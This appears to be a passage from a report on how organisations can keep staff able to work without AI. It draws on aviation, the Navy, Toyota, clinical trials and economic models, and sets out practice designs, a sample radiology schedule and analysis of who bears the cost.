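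The Navy also had advantages that other organisations may lack. The method is centuries old and well documented, and it doesn't change when a supplier updates its software. Fleet training stopped for only about five years, so many officers who had learned the skill would still have been serving. An organisation that waited until a whole generation had retired would find it harder to restart training.

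### Toyota's manual production lines

Around 2011, Toyota began setting up production lines in Japan where people did work that robots could do. By 2014 it had more than 100 such workplaces, according to The Truth About Cars' *At Toyota, Craftsmen Get Hands-On In Search Of Innovation* (2014). In one, workers turned and hammered red-hot steel into crankshafts, the engine part that converts the pistons' movement into rotation.

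Mitsuru Kawai, who had worked at Toyota for about half a century, led the effort. The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) reports that the company's president had asked him to promote craftsmanship. Toyota continued to use automation, and at one of its plants 760 robots took part in 96 percent of the production process, according to the NZ Herald.

Kawai wanted workers who could improve the automated lines. In Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*, he argues that someone who only pushes buttons doesn't know what is happening inside the machine, and that today's machines cannot train the next generation. Toyota describes the method as doing a job by hand first, removing waste until anyone can do it, and only then building it into a machine. People who do the work themselves may see how to improve the machine, which gives organisations another reason to keep unaided skill,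 besides its use in measurement, fallback, judging output and training successors.

Kawai also used manual work for teaching. In *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes*, Liker describes a simple, very old production line that Toyota brought from Brazil to teach younger workers the basics of its methods.

Work on the crankshaft line reportedly cut wasted material by about 10 percent, and NZ Herald reports that the line became 96 percent shorter in three years. Gray's *Replacing Robots with People at Toyota* reports a smaller reduction, 50 percent in floor space, for what it calls the "basic TPS line". It also reports large gains in productivity and quality on the automated lines.

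These figures come from Toyota or from admirers of its methods, and none includes a comparison with a similar line that stayed automated. Skilled staff who spent three years looking for savings might have found many of them without working the steel by hand. The reports also date from the early years of the project, so they don't show how long the manual lines lasted. Toyota still teaches the principle of working by hand first, but it could do that with far fewer than 100 manual workplaces.

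### What AI-assisted work can borrow

The most useful idea from aviation may be the rule for people who have fallen out of practice. A bank could require a loan officer who hasn't assessed an application without AI for three months to assess several unaided, under a colleague's supervision, before acting as a fallback. This would take little staff time, because it would affect only those who have lapsed. The bank shouldn't copy the airlines' figure of three landings in 90 days, which may not be enough even for landings and isn't evidence of how much practice loan officers need.

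The studies of pilots also suggest what loan officers should practise. Recalculating a few ratios by hand is like holding a steady course. It is harder to notice that an applicant's accounts don't add up and work out why, so the test should include that, with no hint of where the problem lies. The AI should be switched off during the test, or staff will turn it on as early as pilots turn on the autopilot. The bank should also record how much unaided work people do, which most of the airlines in the audit did not.

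Most offices lack the equipment and standards that make it manageable to maintain manual skill in aviation. A simulator can reproduce an engine failure as often as an instructor likes without endangering anyone, and the instructor can then check whether the pilot's path stayed within the permitted limits. Few such limits exist for a legal memo or a hiring decision, and two experienced managers may disagree about which candidate was better even years later. Radiology is closer to aviation because hospitals can reuse old scans with known diagnoses.

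Pilots can also find a faulty instrument by comparing it with another. When one altimeter is wrong, another in the same cockpit is usually right. Someone reading an AI summary of a long contract can check it only by reading the contract, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Airlines also have a regulator that can stop a pilot from flying. Doctors need licences too, but most office workers don't, and a manager facing a deadline can easily postpone their practice of unaided work. A company can make the skill a formal requirement, as the Navy did, without an outside regulator. But it can drop the requirement as quickly as it adopted it, just as the Navy dropped celestial navigation.

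Practicing by hand also adds less time to a pilot's work than to a software developer's. An approach flown by hand takes about as long as one flown by autopilot, and the pilot is on duty either way. One developer in METR's second trial avoided doing tasks without AI when they would take 20 hours instead of two. A developer who did one such task without AI each month would spend an extra 18 hours on it, more than two working days.

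## Ways to organise unaided practice in AI-assisted work

Practising without AI can take much less time than doing a whole task unaided, which might mean spending 20 hours on work that AI could finish in two. For example, a doctor who writes down a diagnosis before looking at the software's answer practises unaided and loses perhaps a minute. Organisations can choose from at least seven designs, which differ in how much time they take and how well they serve the four purposes of unaided skill.

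| Design | Purposes it serves best | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Random days or cases without AI | Baseline, fallback | Used in research |
| A judgement recorded before the AI's advice | Judging output, training | Used in experiments and at least one large company |
| Separate human and AI judgements, combined afterwards | Baseline, judging output | Tested in studies, proposed for routine work |
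| A minimum number of unaided cases before AI access | Training | Proposed for clinicians, some use reported |
| A standing team without AI | Baseline | Mostly an idea, though Toyota's manual lines were similar |
| Simulated cases and periodic tests | Fallback, judging output | Routine for pilots, proposed for clinicians |
| Routing some tasks to people | Fallback, training | Proposed |

Clinicians tend to favour measures to preserve unaided skills. Cancer-care staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested requiring some work without AI, such as having radiologists outline structures on scans by hand. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for measures against deskilling, though most of them had little or no AI in their own work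 yet. By contrast, the developers METR studied avoided unaided tasks once AI was saving them hours.

### Random days without AI

The Polish colonoscopy clinics, which Sánchez notes were part of a trial called ACCEPT, switched their detection software on and off by date. Other clinics could draw lots each day to decide whether to use theirs. On days without AI, doctors do the whole procedure unaided, which provides baseline results and lets them practise for a software failure.

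Patients bear most of the burden of days without AI, because they lose whatever benefit the software would have brought. A clinic can stop staff from moving difficult patients to days with AI by fixing its appointments first, then drawing lots each morning to decide whether to use AI that day.

Nobody knows how many days without AI a doctor needs to maintain their skills. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas than before, while the Japanese doctors worked both with and without AI for three years and their performance did not decline.

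Drawing lots for each patient would make the two groups more alike, but doctors would have to switch back and forth all day. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research, includes an experiment in which people in a simulated cockpit switched between manual and automatic control 3 to 10 times in 20 minutes. Early results suggested that they performed worse when they switched more often. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report describes a similar disruption among students playing Tetris. In both cases, though, people switched in the middle of a task, while a doctor who switches between patients has a natural break.

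The same NRC report describes a version of this approach for control rooms. NuScale, a company designing a nuclear plant with up to 12 reactors run from one room, planned to have operators periodically do normally automated tasks by hand. In 2016 it had not yet finished the design, so there were no results to report.

### A judgement before the AI's advice

In one design, the software hides its advice until a person has recorded a judgement. The person then sees the advice and makes the final decision, so they still benefit from AI. The record shows what they thought alone and how often they changed their mind.

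BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that doctors should form their own view before they see the AI's answer. A doctor's first thought is often partial or wrong, it says, but having to commit to it develops judgement. Doctors who always start from the AI's answer may become "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch". According to *Managing the Human Fallback*, the oil company Shell similarly requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI.

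The design fails if doctors enter "normal" after a glance because they know they will see the AI's marks next. A hospital could check for this by recording how long doctors spend on the first reading and discussing with them the cancers they found only after seeing the AI's marks.

For long tasks, making the first judgement unaided exercises only part of the skill. For example, a developer could spend half an hour writing down how they would build a program before handing the task to an agent. This takes far less time than writing the program alone and gives the developer practice in software design, but not in debugging.

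There is some evidence on how accurate doctors are when they record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, but it doesn't show whether they keep their skills. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining doctors with AI in four medical studies, and recording a judgement first was not the most accurate in any of them. Showing the AI's advice from the start worked best for reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), with 82 percent accuracy. For MRI scans, X-rays and endoscopy, the best arrangement hid the AI's advice from the doctor and used it to decide when to ask a second doctor, with accuracy of 87, 89 and 85 percent respectively.

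### Separate judgements, combined afterwards

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple rule in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and they make their mistakes independently. The rule then gives the right answer with probability

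*pm* + *p*²(1 − *m*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*m*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the machine.

If people are right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent, the rule gets 92.8 percent of cases right, which is better than either alone. A second person has to decide the 26 percent of cases where the first person and the machine disagree. If deskilling lowered people's accuracy to 70 percent, the rule would get only 86.8 percent right, less than the machine alone, and 34 percent of cases would need a second person. A rising rate of disagreement can therefore be a sign of lost skill, as long as neither the software nor the mix of cases has changed.

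People and machines often make the same mistakes, so the rule did less well on real data. Berger and colleagues applied it to existing human and machine answers in six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, reoffending and world events. They compared it with a majority vote in which a third person is consulted only if the first two disagree. The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 2.3 percentage points for reoffending and up to 10.4 points for one set of skin cancer images. It also needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone in all six datasets.

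An organisation that uses this rule may therefore give up some accuracy to keep people involved. A person judges every case without help, so staff practise constantly and the organisation has a continuous baseline. The rule saves labour only where several people would otherwise judge each case. European guidelines, for example, recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and Berger and colleagues suggest that screening units could use the rule. A unit that normally has one radiologist per scan would need more staff time to use it.

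When the first person and the machine make the same mistake, nobody else looks at the case. A unit can reduce the risk of a missed cancer by setting the software to flag more scans as suspicious, which sends more of them to a second doctor. The reanalysis also can't show whether people would take less care if they knew a machine was checking them, because the people in the datasets answered without such a check.

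### A minimum number of unaided cases

A hospital can make trainees wait for AI until they have handled a set number of cases alone. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps reach basic competence before they get access to AI in clinical care. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists minimum case numbers and staged access among the measures institutions use to keep workers involved.

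This design mainly serves training. It creates a record of each trainee's unaided results, which the hospital can later use to measure any deskilling. But it does not maintain the skill of someone who passed the threshold ten years ago. It also takes up supervisors' time, and trainees can easily evade it by using a chatbot on their phones.

The number of cases a trainee has read is also a poor measure of competence. At six cancers per thousand women, 200 ordinary mammograms contain about one cancer, so a trainee could meet a 200-case minimum after seeing almost no cancers. A better rule would also require a test on scans chosen to include many cancers.

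The evidence for making trainees wait before using AI is mixed. In the trial with patent lawyers, experienced staff gained unaided skill from using AI and juniors on average did not, which suggests that people learn more from AI once they know the basics. But the three Polish doctors who learned colonoscopy with detection software later found more adenomas unaided than the three who learned without it. Delaying their use of the software might have made their training less effective.

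Trainees may also need to practise both by hand and with automation. In an experiment described by the NRC, trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised with varying amounts of automation understood its role better than those who trained mostly by hand or mostly with heavy automation.

### A standing team or a rotation

An organisation could also have some people always work without AI. Toyota's manual production lines came close to this, although their main purpose was to improve the automated lines. Alternatively, everyone could take turns working without AI.

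A standing team is a cleaner baseline because its members have no habit of waiting for the software. Their results estimate how well the organisation would do if it had never adopted AI. Results from a rotation instead estimate how well the present staff would do if the AI failed tomorrow. If doctors search less carefully because they are used to AI, their unaided results will reflect this decline. The decline distorts a baseline meant to show what AI has added since its introduction, but managers planning for an AI failure need to know about it.

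A small team that does all the unaided work soon stops representing everyone else. If the colonoscopy unit that does 500 of its 10,000 yearly procedures without AI has 20 doctors, those 500 are one doctor's work for a year, so the team would be a single person. If the doctors took turns instead, each would do 25 unaided procedures a year, or about one a fortnight.

A larger team helps only up to a point. Suppose doctors' true detection rates typically differ from the unit's average by five percentage points. A randomly chosen team of four would typically differ from that average by about two points, however many procedures it did. Volunteers might be unusually confident in their own skill. The team would also get more unaided practice than its colleagues every year, and less experience of judging the AI's output.

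The team would also be a weak fallback if the software failed, because its four doctors can do only 2,000 procedures a year. The other 16 would still have to do 8,000 without the software. A rotation prepares all 20 doctors, though 25 unaided procedures a year each may not be enough to keep them in practice.

Longer turns could combine some advantages of both. If the unit did 2,000 procedures a year without AI, each doctor could work unaided for about ten weeks, doing about 100 procedures. The unit could then compare the first half of everyone's turn with the second. If AI habits had lowered detection by six percentage points and the doctors recovered during their turn, 1,000 procedures in each half would be enough to show the recovery. The later results would also be closer to those of a standing team.

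If AI raises adenoma detection by 2.9 percentage points, as the Polish figures suggest, this arrangement would lead doctors to miss adenomas in about 58 patients a year that they would have found with AI, four times as many patients as with 500 unaided procedures. A unit could justify this more easily for one year, to find out how much AI habits distort its baseline, than permanently.

### Simulated cases and periodic tests

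Hospitals can test doctors on stored scans, much as airlines test pilots in simulators, and software companies can test engineers on old faults whose causes are known. Ophthalmology Times reports recommendations, based on flight safety, that hospitals measure how well clinicians perform without AI and, once AI is in use, set a minimum amount of unaided practice. *Flight rules for clinical AI* also calls for monitoring clinicians' competence over time to catch early signs that they are failing to acquire skills.

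Simulated cases are an efficient way to practise rare problems. In one afternoon, a radiologist can work through many cancers that the software missed, a kind of case they might otherwise see only a few times a year. Mistakes on simulated cases harm no patients, and everyone can take the same test. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the work of collecting cases with known answers.

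Doctors learn what to expect from a test and remember striking scans, so the set has to change, but a new set may be easier or harder than the last. Hospitals could check whether the difficulty has changed by reusing a few old scans or giving both sets to doctors from another hospital. Drills for software failure should also simulate the software stopping halfway through a busy shift, because reading 50 scans in a quiet room doesn't prepare doctors for that.

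No one has established how often people should be tested. Testing every six months is a cautious place to start, because newly trained people in Tatel and Ackerman's analysis lost half of their gain in accuracy in roughly that time.

### Routing tasks to people

A company that uses AI agents to assign work could have them give some of it to people for practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, suggests that such a system should "perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that it would otherwise give to a machine. For junior staff, it would track each person's skills and choose tasks just beyond their current level. AI would help with templates and parts of the work at first, then withdraw as the person improved. The researchers also suggest asking experts to explain their judgements, or to list in advance what might go wrong.

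The paper proposes this approach but doesn't test it. The system would give more practice to the people who need it, while random unaided days give everyone the same amount. But it would need regular unaided tests to measure each person's skill, because assisted work doesn't reveal it. The tasks it chooses also couldn't serve as a baseline, because it would pick them to suit each person. And a manager who is short of time can turn off the unaided practice with one setting.

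Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a simple form of routing in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants did several tasks at once in a flight simulation over three 30-minute sessions. They handled tracking and fuel by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines and sometimes failed. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes. Those who had done so then noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than those who had never taken over.

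Morrison's collection describes an experiment of the same design with 18 people who were not pilots. In the first 40 minutes, they noticed about 35 percent of the failures. After the manual spell, those who had taken over noticed about 62 percent. The benefit faded with time, but in a further experiment, a second manual spell 20 minutes after the first helped sustain it. Experienced pilots also improved after working by hand.

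Some participants took over only if they had been monitoring poorly, and this worked about as well as having everyone take over. That supports giving practice to those who need it. But the ten-minute manual spell was too short to rebuild a lost skill, so it probably restored people's attention instead. The result supports giving reviewers of AI output short spells of doing the work themselves, perhaps several times a day, but it doesn't show that such spells preserve a skill for years. There is some evidence that switching between manual and automatic control helps people retain manual skills, but Brian Hilburn, who worked on these experiments, described it as preliminary and noted that it came mostly from control and monitoring tasks.

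### Showing people how much they hand over

Routing takes the choice away from workers. An alternative is to let them choose when to use AI and show them what they give up by using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in the United Kingdom, who practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had an assistant that gave hints unless they asked for the complete answer. After each problem, some received metacognitive feedback, which is intended to help people think about their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding.

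| Group | People | Share of practice problems where they asked for the answer | Unaided test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups with AI, feedback lowered the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% CI 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly (odds ratio 1.51, 95% CI 0.98 to 2.33). Unadjusted test scores were about 66% with feedback and about 60% without it.

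Both effects were only just statistically significant, in one-tailed tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. People who got the feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of asking for one answer after another. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it.

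The points had no clear effect on either outcome. People earned ten points for a correct answer if they worked alone or used only hints, and one point if they asked for the answer. They used the assistant less overall, but Maier and colleagues found no significant drop in requests for complete answers. The points were worth no money, so a bonus at work might have more effect. Still, an employer who rewards people for using less AI may discourage helpful questions as well as harmful ones.

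This kind of feedback would be easy to add to a coding assistant or a legal research tool. It cannot replace scheduled practice, because people can ignore it when they are busy. The experiment tested people minutes after practising, so it doesn't show whether they would still heed the feedback after seeing it every day for a year.

### A schedule for one unit

The hypothetical reading unit of twelve radiologists introduced at the start could combine several of these designs. Suppose it has three trainees and reads 20,000 screening mammograms and about 7,000 emergency head scans a year. The times below are assumptions.

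| Work | Schedule | Purpose | Radiologists' extra time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | In half of all sessions, chosen by lot, doctors record a reading before the AI's marks appear | Baseline | 56 hours |
| Stored mammograms | Twice a year, each doctor reads 50 without AI, 20 of them with cancer, and reviews the mistakes | Detecting lost skill, judging output | 48 hours |
| Emergency head scans | Six doctors each work one shift a month without seeing the AI's result | Fallback | 42 hours |
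| Trainees | They read without AI until they pass a test, and a radiologist spends an hour a week with each | Training | 138 hours |

The total is 284 hours, or about 1.4 percent of the twelve radiologists' working time if each works 1,700 hours a year. Nearly half of those hours are teaching, much of which the unit would have to do anyway.

The recorded readings show how many more cancers doctors find with the AI's help. Over a year, they would cover 10,000 mammograms with about 60 cancers. If doctors found 48 of these before seeing the AI's marks and 53 afterwards, the marks helped them find five more, though the AI's real contribution would be smaller if the first readings were careless.

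Sixty cancers are too few to reveal gradual deskilling, since the unit could reliably detect only a fall of more than 20 percentage points from one year to the next. The tests can detect a fall of seven or eight points if the sets are equally hard, because twelve doctors who each see 40 cancers a year in tests provide 480 readings of cancers.

The head scans need more care because they are urgent. The unit would schedule the unaided shifts for times when a second radiologist is on duty to see the AI's result immediately and step in if the first has missed something urgent. With about seven head scans per shift, each of the six doctors would read 84 a year unaided. A doctor who misses two months would work a supervised shift before returning to the fallback rota, much as a lapsed pilot makes supervised landings.

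The unit should base its changes on the results. If test scores fall, doctors need more practice, and the unit could start by doubling the number of stored scans. If scores hold steady but doctors spend less and less time on their first readings, they are probably making less effort on ordinary days. More tests would not fix that, so the unit could instead show each doctor the cancers they found only after the marks appeared.

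## Deciding which skills to keep, in whom, and who pays

The reading unit's schedule takes 284 hours a year and covers a few skills in one department. A large bank has hundreds of kinds of job and cannot do the same for all of them. Its managers have to decide which skills are worth keeping, which staff should practise them, and who pays for the practice.

### A score for each role

In *When Not to Automate* (July 2026), Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica propose a procedure for deciding which roles a company should leave to people. They work at the AI laboratory of Santander, a Spanish bank. They argue that companies usually judge automation by its effect on costs, speed and errors, and so miss slower losses. Their procedure scores a role on four of these losses, from 0 (no risk) to 1. It then checks the role against five gates in order, and the first gate the role fails decides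 the outcome.

| Gate | What the role needs to pass | Outcome if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | Preserve |
| Tacit knowledge | Risk of losing know-how that staff cannot fully write down is below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Resilience | Risk of coping badly with failures is below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Regulation | Risk from present or future rules on human review is below 0.70 | Hybrid |
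| Trust | Risk of losing the trust of customers or staff is below 0.70 | Augment |

"Preserve" means people keep the role. In a hybrid role, AI does the work and a person supervises. In an augmented role, AI assists and a person decides. If a role passes all five gates, the company takes a weighted average of its four risk scores. If the average is 0.60 or more, the role becomes hybrid. Otherwise, the company automates it and reviews the decision every quarter.

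The score for tacit knowledge is

risk = 0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*

Here *κ* is how far written rules can capture the job. It is lower for jobs that need more expert judgement, have more exceptions or are less well documented. *IR* (irreversibility) rises with the experience and training the job requires, and is higher if only a few people have the knowledge. *CM* (criticality) rises with the harm an error would cause and the number of other tasks that depend on the role.

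One of the paper's examples is a role that requires five years' experience and six months' training. Only a few people have the knowledge, errors are serious, and three other tasks depend on the role. After rescaling, *κ* is 0.41, *IR* is 0.44 and *CM* is 0.64, so the risk is 0.4 × (1 − 0.41) + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.56, and the role passes. If it required ten years' experience and two years' training, *IR* would rise to 1 and the risk to 0.73, and the bank would keep people in the role.

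Other examples have different outcomes. Typing in invoices scores zero for tacit knowledge and passes every gate, so the bank automates it. Coaching for managers becomes an augmented role because managers expect to talk to a person. Approving loans in Britain scores 0.85 for regulation, which makes it hybrid. Incident triage (deciding how to respond when the bank's software breaks) scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge but 0.82 for resilience. It has no manual backup, the bank can tolerate only an hour without it, and five other systems depend on it, so people keep the role.

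The laboratory's own experts chose the weights and thresholds by judgement, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues state that these are not official Santander policy. The roles are simplified profiles, and a comparison with past automation decisions has no results yet. The three internal examples that failed a gate would still fail if the threshold were 14 percent higher, so those outcomes don't depend on its exact value, but this doesn't show that the scores predict any real loss. Two analysts could also give the same job different scores, on a scale of one to five, for how much expert judgement it requires, and nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

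One part of the resilience score seems to work backwards. A role in which staff detect new kinds of threat gets a risk score about 0.17 lower than one in which they don't, although losing those staff would presumably do more harm. That difference is larger than the 0.12 by which incident triage fails the gate.

The procedure also deals awkwardly with skill loss over time. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that the tacit-knowledge score rises by 0.03 a year, because staff see fewer routine cases once AI handles them. The role that scored 0.56 would therefore reach 0.71 after five years and fail the gate. The procedure responds by approving automation now and setting a date to reconsider. But by then the staff may have left or forgotten the work, and the bank would have to pay to bring people back. If a role is likely to fail in five years, its staff need to keep doing some of the work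 without AI from the start.

Hybrid roles have a similar problem. They satisfy a rule that requires human supervision, but a supervisor who only watches AI approve loans gets little practice at assessing them. The procedure includes a warning for processes in which AI does at least 80 percent of the work, measured by time, but a legal requirement for a person at any step cancels it. A bank could therefore automate four of the five steps in issuing a loan and get no warning, even if the person doing the fifth could not do the others.

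The gates for tacit knowledge and resilience cover much of the case for keeping a fallback, but no gate covers the need for an unaided baseline or for people who can judge the AI's output. A bank using the procedure would have to consider those needs separately.

### Which workers should practise

A bank that decides to preserve a skill still has to choose who practises it. *Managing the Human Fallback* analyses this choice with a two-period model of a firm. The firm decides how much to involve each worker (the worker's "engagement", in the paper's terms) in a task that AI usually does better.

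The model separates an AI's capability from its reliability. Capability, *α*, is how much correct work the AI does when it functions. Reliability is how often it functions, or 1 − *π*, where *π* is the probability that it fails. A navigation system that always works but chooses slow routes is reliable but not very capable.

When the AI functions, output is

*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*)

where *s* is the worker's unaided skill, *h* is the level of engagement from 0 to 1, and *δ* is how much engagement affects output. If the worker is less skilled than the AI, more engagement means less output now. When the AI fails, output is simply *s*. Skill in the next period is

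*s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

where *φ* is the rate of learning and *γ* the rate of forgetting. More engagement now therefore means more skill later.

If workers cannot change employers, the firm wants skill only as a fallback, and it engages its least skilled workers most. In one of the paper's examples, the AI has a capability of 0.5 and fails 45 percent of the time, though the firm expects the failure rate to drop to 35 percent. Solving the model with those values gives a target skill of about 0.25 for every worker.

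| Worker's skill now | Engagement | Skill in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.38 |

The firm lets its best worker's skill decline because that worker will still be above the target. Output gives the firm no reason to prefer training one worker over another. Weaker workers learn more from the same engagement, but the firm loses proportionally more output, so the loss per unit of skill is the same for everyone. The firm prefers to train weaker workers because the model assumes that wages rise more and more steeply with skill, so a small improvement adds less to a weak worker's wage than to a strong one's.

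The fallback motive can also disappear. With the other values unchanged, this firm would engage nobody if it expected the AI to fail less than about 10 percent of the time, and most companies would not buy a system that failed that often. But the model counts a failure only as lost output, so it leaves out further harm, such as the harm to a stroke patient whose scan a hospital cannot read. Where a rare failure could do that much damage, a fallback may be worth keeping even if the AI is far more reliable.

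The model also assumes that each worker takes over only their own work. In the reading unit, six doctors on a rota can cover urgent scans for everyone. An organisation that can share a fallback this way doesn't need to bring every weak worker up to a minimum standard, and might do better to keep a few strong ones in practice.

### Competition for skilled workers

Workers who can change employers may choose a job partly for the skills it will give them. If pay is much the same everywhere, a firm can attract them by giving them more of the work. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, this can reverse the earlier result, so that firms engage the most skilled of the workers still below the AI's level.

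More skilled workers cost less to engage because their output is close to the AI's. Extra skill is also worth more to them because wages rise more steeply at higher skill levels. A law firm that wanted only a fallback might give unaided drafting to its weakest associates, while one that feared losing its strongest associates might give it to them instead. The weakest could then get the least practice, although they would struggle most if the software failed.

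The AI's capability and its reliability affect this choice differently. When a firm wants only a fallback, future improvements in capability make no difference, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is not working. When firms compete for workers, a more capable AI increases engagement in the model's last period because, by assumption, workers learn more from a system that is further ahead of them.

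A more reliable AI can increase or reduce engagement. The learning term contains *π*(1 − *π*), which is largest when the AI fails half the time. The reasoning is that workers learn from seeing good output when the AI works and from doing the job alone when it fails. If failures drop from 50 to 5 percent, a given amount of engagement teaches less than a fifth as much. If the AI fails nearly all the time, workers have little good output to learn from, and the firm loses too much production. Engagement can therefore be worth most when the failure rate is between these extremes.

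This pattern depends on the assumption that people need to learn from both the AI's output and its failures. It weakens or disappears if they learn from only one of these. Organisations can provide the same practice by switching off a reliable system on chosen days, so the pattern is no reason to want an AI that fails half the time.

The model does show why they may have to. With the learning and forgetting rates in the example, a worker needs 57 percent engagement to maintain their skill when the AI fails 45 percent of the time, and 92 percent when it fails 5 percent of the time. These figures illustrate Bainbridge's argument that better automation leaves fewer natural occasions to practise. But engagement in the model includes reviewing the AI's work as well as doing the task, and the trials with programmers and pupils suggest people learn much more from some kinds of involvement than others.

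### Why employers may not pay

Even an employer who knows which skills matter may hope that someone else will pay for them, for a reason the economist Gary Becker set out in 1962. Suppose a year of unaided practice costs a hospital $10,000 of a radiologist's time and makes the radiologist worth $12,000 a year more to any hospital. In a fully competitive market, the hospital must raise the radiologist's pay by $12,000 a year or lose them to a rival, so it gets no return on the $10,000. Becker concluded that workers would pay for such training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned.

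Trainees often accept lower wages while they learn, but an experienced radiologist is unlikely to take a pay cut to practise reading scans without AI. Employers have more reason to pay for skills that are useful only to them, such as knowing how to run a bank's own ageing payment system by hand. They may also pay for skills that are useful to other employers if wages don't fully reflect the value of those skills, according to research cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*.

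In the paper's model, competition reduces investment in skill if workers care little about what a job will teach them. Two identical firms can end up with one training workers and the other hiring them later. In one example, the firm that trains nobody earns 7.73 per worker and the firm that trains earns 7.47. Large American law firms could face this problem because they already hire many of their associates from other firms.

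Measuring a baseline is even easier to leave to others. If one hospital measures how well radiologists read scans without a particular product, every hospital that uses the product can learn from the results. Each hospital therefore has a reason to wait for another to take the measurement, which strengthens the case for sharing the cost.

Managers who expect to move on have less reason than their organisation to pay for keeping skills, which is how the augmentation trap arises. In Catrinescu's model of a firm run by managers with a three-year horizon, lost skill doesn't reduce output until 2032. A manager who introduced AI in 2026 and left in 2029 would see only the savings. The firm's capacity for work that AI cannot do starts to fall before 2032, and the total loss reaches 41 to 79 percent by 2035 to 2050. These forecasts rest on assumed values, but the delay is plausible because experienced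 staff can cover for missing successors until they retire.

Accounting makes this worse because companies record wages and software costs but generally cannot list their employees' skills as an asset, so no loss appears when those skills fade. If the reading unit cancelled its schedule, it would free 284 hours at once but lose the tests on stored scans, which were its only reliable way of detecting a decline. The manager could therefore report a saving and would have no evidence of harm.

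### Why workers delegate too much

Workers also have their own reasons to delegate to AI. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes a worker who weighs the value of the result to the organisation against the effort of doing the task. Suppose using AI for a report costs the employer an average of $15 in extra errors but saves the analyst effort they value at $20. The analyst uses AI, although the employer would prefer otherwise. The analyst gains more than the employer loses, so this is not necessarily wasteful, but neither figure includes the practice the analyst misses.

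Gans also explains why employers may overestimate AI and so undervalue unaided skill. He compares AI's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80 percent of the bridge, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a company that tests AI on one question from each subject may give too little weight to the large areas where the AI is weak. Its staff will then need their own skill more often than the company expected from the test.

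The harm delegation does to the employer depends on whether workers can check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to delegate and how carefully to check. In its main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and success matters more to the employer than to the worker. The table shows the model's solution for a worker who finds the task moderately tiring (2.5 on the model's scale).

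| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches 81% of the AI's errors | 4.9 | 10.1 |

Someone who is very good at finding errors delegates to the AI and checks its work, and both the worker and the employer gain. Someone who is poor at finding errors gains too little from checking to justify the effort, so they delegate without checking and the employer loses. Neither worker is lazy or mistaken about the AI. If skill at checking comes partly from doing the task, an employer who lets that skill fade may turn workers who check into workers who don't.

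Employers could pay people to think for themselves. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses improved the joint performance of people and AI, but they also made the work more mentally demanding and reduced the share of tasks people completed. Workers' beliefs about AI also affect their effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds, in a mathematical model, that workers who underestimate AI make more effort, which can bring them closer to what the firm wants, while those who overestimate it make too little.

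Employers can also assess skills in appraisals. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) reports that managers at CNIL, the French data protection authority, assess whether staff can challenge AI output. This gives staff a personal reason to keep the skill, but managers can judge it fairly only by giving them output with known errors.

### What employers and staff believe

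Surveys, which record opinions rather than measure skill, suggest that many employers see a problem but few have acted on it. Goel and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, but only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted measures against it, and a third had not explicitly discussed it.

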